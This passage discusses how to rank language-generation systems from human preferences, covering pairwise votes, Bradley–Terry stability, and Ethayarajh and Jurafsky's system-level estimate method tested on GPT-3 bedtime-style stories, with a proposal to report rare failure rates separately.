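Even a stable ranking may not show which system people should use. Suppose A writes slightly better bedtime stories than B on 95% of prompts and wins 60% of those votes, but on the other 5% it adds a gruesome murder and loses every vote. A still wins 57% of votes overall, but few parents would choose it. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) make this objection in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, arguing that there is no neutral way to turn preferences between single texts into a preference between systems, because one person may care about the typical text and another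 about the worst.

Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, provide some evidence that a few very bad outputs affect a Bradley–Terry ranking less than they affect average scores. They added long random strings to 5% of the texts from several systems and compared outputs by their closeness to a correct answer. The damaged systems fell to near the bottom on two average error scores, while the Bradley–Terry ranking stayed largely the same. A program made these comparisons, but human votes don't record how much worse the losing text was either.

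Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose asking workers about the systems directly. Each worker reads several texts from both systems, then estimates from 0 to 100 "the % chance that system X is a better writer than system Y". Researchers then test whether the average estimate differs from 50%. They can also ask the question with the systems swapped and exclude workers whose two answers add up to more than 110%.

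The researchers tested the method with 90 crowd workers, who read stories that a human and four sizes of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, had written for five prompts. The researchers expected workers to prefer each model's stories to those of the next smaller model, to prefer human stories to the smallest model's, and to see no difference between human stories and the largest model's. The same workers also rated the stories from 1 to 5.

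| Comparison in Ethayarajh and Jurafsky | Expected | Average estimate that the first is better | Difference in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest GPT-3 and human | Human better | 42.0% | −0.82 |
| Second smallest and smallest | Second smallest better | 68.8% | 0.64 |
| Second largest and second smallest | Second largest better | 63.0% | 0.32 (not significant) |
| Largest and second largest | Largest better | 57.5% | 0.24 (not significant) |
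| Human and largest | No difference | 54.4% (not significant) | −0.39 |

The estimates matched all five expectations and the ratings matched two. However, the human's advantage over the smallest model was significant only at the 10% level, and one of the five matches was a failure to find a difference. Workers also gave the human a 58% chance of being better than the smallest GPT-3, compared with 69% for the second-smallest model. The human's figure should have been the higher of the two if people write about as well as the largest model.

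The experiment compared the new method with ratings, not pairwise votes, so it doesn't show that pairwise voting would have missed any of the five expected results. It also didn't test whether the new method detects rare disasters.

There are good reasons to doubt that it would. If 2% of a system's stories are disastrous, a worker who reads five of them has about a 10% chance of seeing one, so about 90% of workers would answer without having seen the problem. The method also doesn't measure the size of a preference, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge, so an average of 70% could reflect a small advantage that most workers noticed. Each worker provides one estimate per pair of systems, so the invented group would have 15 observations instead of 300.

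Pairwise votes can show that readers usually prefer A's story to B's, and rare failures by A don't make that claim false. Those failures matter if the group recommends A for use. The group could look for them in the same study by asking workers, after each vote, to mark any unusable story and say why. If a system fails on 2% of prompts, a study with 100 prompts has an 87% chance of including at least one failure, and three workers would read it. The group could then report A's win rate and failure rate separately, so that a publisher of bedtime stories could decide whether A produces unsuitable stories, such as ones with murders, too often to use.
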